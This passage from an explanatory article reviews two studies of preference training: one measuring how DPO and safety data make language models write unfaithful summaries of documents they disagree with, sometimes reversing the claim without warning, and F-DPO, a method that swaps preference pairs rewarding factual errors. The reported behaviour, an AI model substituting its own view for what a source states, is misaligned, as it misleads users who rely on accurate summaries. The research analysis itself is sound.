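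They tested 22 models and training checkpoints from eight families, including Llama-3.1, Tulu-3, OLMo-3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model summarised every document in one sentence. A judge model, Qwen-2.5 32B, classed a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as the document stated it, with or without a separate note that the claim was wrong. The judge's verdicts matched the majority view of five annotators on all 100 test items.

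When GPT-4o summarised a document asserting that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, it said the study found "consistent evidence refuting the claim". The summary is closer to the truth than the document is, but it reverses what the document reports, and a reader has no way to tell. GPT-4o made this error even though the prompt told it to report only what the document stated. Such failures were rare with that instruction, which raised the share of its summaries of opposing documents that were faithful from 78.6% to 96.1%. The same instruction made the final 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 less faithful, lowering its share from 73.2% to 68.0%.

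Zahraei and colleagues measure the effect of disagreement by subtracting the share of faithful summaries for opposing documents from the share for confirming ones. This gap was positive for all 22 models, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 released intermediate checkpoints, which show how the gap changed during training. Each cell gives the gap after SFT, after DPO, and in the final model, which was also trained by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

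| Model | Safety | Capability | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3, 8 billion | 10.8 → 52.4 → 47.9 | 6.1 → 21.0 → 15.7 | 0.6 → −3.0 → −1.9 |
| Tulu-3, 70 billion | 7.5 → 63.4 → 64.8 | 5.7 → 21.0 → 19.4 | −1.0 → −1.3 → −0.9 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 5.9 → 17.6 → 18.4 | 9.7 → 13.7 → 15.3 | 0.0 → 1.3 → 0.0 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 16.8 → 44.3 → 37.0 | 17.8 → 26.2 → 23.8 | 2.3 → −1.3 → −1.3 |

The gap on safety documents grew at the DPO stage in all four models, by much more than chance could explain. It also grew on capability documents, where a faithful summary would harm nobody. On subjective documents it stayed near zero, presumably because the models had no firm beliefs for the documents to contradict.

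DPO also changed how the summaries failed. The larger Tulu-3 reversed the claim without warning in 6.2% of its summaries of opposing safety documents after SFT, and in 46.9% after DPO. Summaries that merely weakened the claim, for example by turning "confirmed" into "alleges", rose much less, from 2.3% to 4.9%.

These rates come from documents designed to sound authoritative. On 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, seven models wrote unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time. Most of these failures weakened a claim, and only two of 4,592 responses, including those where the model reasoned first, reversed one. Some readers would accept "the writer claims" as a fair summary of a confident Reddit post, so the percentages depend a good deal on how strict the rule is.

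### Scoring the same summaries at every checkpoint

Two checkpoints write different summaries, so comparing their output mixes a change in preference with a change in style. Zahraei and colleagues therefore also kept the summaries fixed. They used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and its base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints:

1. Sample 128 summaries of each document from the final checkpoint.
2. Label each summary faithful or unfaithful, and keep the document only if it has at least one of each.
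3. Score every summary under all four checkpoints and compare the scores within each document.

The score of a summary $y$ of a document $x$ under checkpoint $t$ is

$$s_t(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log P_t(y \mid x) - \log P_t(y)\big],$$

where $|y|$ is the summary's length in tokens. It measures how much more probable the document makes the summary, per token. The Faithful Preference Rate is the share of faithful–unfaithful pairs in which the faithful summary scores higher. The Faithful Preference Gap is the average score of the faithful summaries minus that of the unfaithful ones. The paper computes both for each document and then averages over documents.

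Here are invented scores for five summaries of one document:

| Summary | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Faithful 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unfaithful 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Unfaithful 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unfaithful 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Preference rate** | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| **Preference gap** | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 |

The faithful summary scores higher in five of the six pairs before DPO and in four afterwards. The rate is still above 0.5, but the gap has turned negative because one unfaithful summary's score rose so much. A checkpoint can therefore favour faithful text by one measure but not by the other.

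The rate stayed above 0.5 for every document set at every checkpoint. On safety documents, it dipped sharply at the DPO stage, recovered only partly, and ended below the base model's rate. On capability and subjective documents, it barely dipped and ended above the base model's rate. Zahraei and colleagues plot the rates but don't state the size of the dip. The preference gap on safety documents followed the same course and ended as the lowest of the three sets.

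A rate above 0.5 doesn't mean that the model usually writes the faithful summary, because the score subtracts the probability that the summary would have without the document. Suppose the document recommends that infants sleep on their stomachs, and compare two ten-token summaries:

| Summary | Log-probability per token with the document | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…on their stomachs" (faithful) | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.0 |
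| "…on their backs" (unfaithful) | −1.2 | −2.4 | 1.2 |

The faithful summary scores higher because the document raises its probability more. But the model is about 20 times as likely to write the unfaithful one ($e^{10 \times 0.3} \approx 20$), because that summary was already much more probable without the document.

This may explain an apparent conflict in the results for capability documents. Measured by preference rate, the final OLMo-3 model favoured faithful summaries more strongly than the base model did. But in the summaries it wrote, the gap between confirming and opposing documents grew from 9.7 points after SFT to 15.3 in the final model. Training could have made the model both more sensitive to the document and more confident in its own answer.

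Because of the rule for keeping documents, the subjective curve is probably based on an unusual minority of them. The final OLMo-3 was faithful on about 97% of opposing subjective documents when it took the most probable word at each step, so few of those documents can have produced many unfaithful samples.

### How much of the harm comes from safety data?

One caption in the paper describes the dip on safety documents as "isolating safety supervision as the driver". The dip shows on which documents preferences changed, but not which training examples changed them. For instance, training pairs that reward correcting a user's mistakes could have the same effect on a document about infant sleep.

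A better test is to remove the safety data and train again. Zahraei and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model and the public Tulu-3 training data. They used a classifier to flag responses that contained refusals, warnings or other cautious behaviour. They kept only the examples it confidently classified as free of such behaviour, and repeated some of those to restore the original amount of data. The average score on safety tests after DPO fell from 80.1 to 48.4, so the filter clearly removed much of the safety data. The table gives the faithfulness gap between confirming and opposing documents, in points.

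| Training | Safety | Capability | Subjective | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, safety data removed | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, safety data removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data cut the gap on safety documents after DPO from 40.4 points to 32.9. This 7.5-point drop is probably real, since it is about twice the standard error expected from 386 documents, before allowing for differences between training runs. DPO alone added 23.3 points to the gap with the safety data and 18.0 without it. In Zahraei and colleagues' results, safety supervision accounts for about a fifth of the gap and something else in the training caused most of the harm, although they call safety supervision a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these documents. The filter may have missed some safety-related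 pairs, which would make a fifth too low, but that is a guess until someone inspects the remaining data.

The proposed mechanism is that DPO pairs use a faithful summary of an objectionable document as the rejected response. A test of Tulu-3's reward model, which was trained on preference data of this kind, gives that idea only mixed support. The test compared template-written responses that differed in whether they reported the document's claim. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety documents and 97.4% on subjective ones. In the capability set, however, it scored the faithful response higher in only 23.1% of pairs about plain facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The preference signal therefore seems to penalise repeating a falsehood in some cases, most clearly in cases unrelated to safety.

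#### Preference pairs that reward the faithful summary

If the preference pairs cause the problem, better pairs should reduce it. Zahraei and colleagues reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 with 1,119 pairs in which the chosen response was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected one was unfaithful. They report that this cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

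| Tulu-3, 8 billion | Faithful, confirming | Faithful, opposing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 |
| DPO with faithful summaries chosen | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 |

The improvement over ordinary DPO is less impressive next to the first row, which comes from the paper's main results. The new training started from the SFT checkpoint, which was already slightly more faithful on opposing documents than the retrained model. The run therefore shows that preference training needn't reduce faithfulness as much as ordinary DPO did, but it doesn't show that these pairs taught the model to report claims it rejects. Nobody measured whether the retrained model was still safe or capable.

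### F-DPO: swapping pairs that reward errors

Chaduvula and colleagues repair general preference data instead of replacing it. Their method, F-DPO, appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, labels each response $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains any error or unsupported claim. F-DPO then subtracts the chosen response's label from the rejected response's label to get $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$.

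In the F-DPO paper's example, a rater comparing two answers about the capital of Australia prefers a confident one that names Sydney to a bare "Canberra". The chosen response is wrong ($h_w = 1$) and the rejected one is correct ($h_l = 0$), so $\Delta h = h_l - h_w = -1$. A negative value means that the pair rewards an error, so F-DPO swaps the two responses. "Canberra" becomes the chosen response and $\Delta h$ becomes $+1$. If both responses are factual, or neither is, $\Delta h$ is 0 and F-DPO keeps the rater's preference.

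The loss subtracts an extra amount from the DPO margin wherever the two responses differ in factuality:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big)\Big]$$

The main experiments use a very large $\lambda$ of 100. The paper doesn't state $\beta$, but with the common value of 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ starts at $-10$ for the Canberra pair, which makes the gradient weight almost 1. The weight is still almost 1 when the log-ratios reach $+2$ and $-3$, so F-DPO's updates on these pairs lack the weakening that normally helps keep DPO's output from degenerating. The paper reports no degeneration, perhaps because the learning rate was low.

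The training set has 45,000 pairs, built from a general preference dataset and from answers into which a language model inserted errors. In 20,000 of the pairs, only the chosen response is factual. The next table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, first on held-out data from the same source and then on AlpacaEval, an independent set of general prompts.

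| Model | Held-out: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
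| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual on the held-out data and six of them less factual on AlpacaEval, which supports the worry about general preference pairs. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO for all seven models on the held-out data and for six on AlpacaEval. Its improvement over the starting models is much less certain, because on AlpacaEval it lowered the error rate for four models and raised it for three, including Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out data.

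For five of the models, Chaduvula and colleagues also tested the swap and the margin separately. These are average error rates on the held-out data:

| | No margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Swapped where needed | 16.3% | 7.9% |

The margin helped more than the swap, and the formula suggests why. Without a swap, a pair that rewards an error has $\Delta h = -1$, so the loss adds 100 instead of subtracting it and the gradient weight falls to almost nothing. The margin by itself therefore makes training ignore the bad pairs. (The 13.1% is slightly doubtful, because the paper prints identical results for two of the five models in that setting.)

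GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, and its factuality scores reflected more than accuracy. It gave 1 out of 10 to a playful guide to hiding a divorce from lawyers, and 9 to a refusal to help someone bypass encryption. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from more refusals, which would not help someone who wants a summary.

F-DPO is designed to improve factual accuracy about the world, and Chaduvula and colleagues report no test on summaries, so any benefit there needs separate evidence. The rule could even make summaries less faithful. Suppose a rater prefers the ferry summary that calls Bergen "Norway's second-largest city" to one that omits the remark. The remark is true, so a judge of world facts would label both summaries factual, and F-DPO would leave the unfaithful one as chosen. With the document on nuclear radiation, the faithful summary repeats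 a falsehood and the unfaithful one corrects it. If a rater had rightly preferred the faithful summary, a judge of world facts would cause F-DPO to swap the pair. A version for summaries would have to label each one by whether its source supports it.
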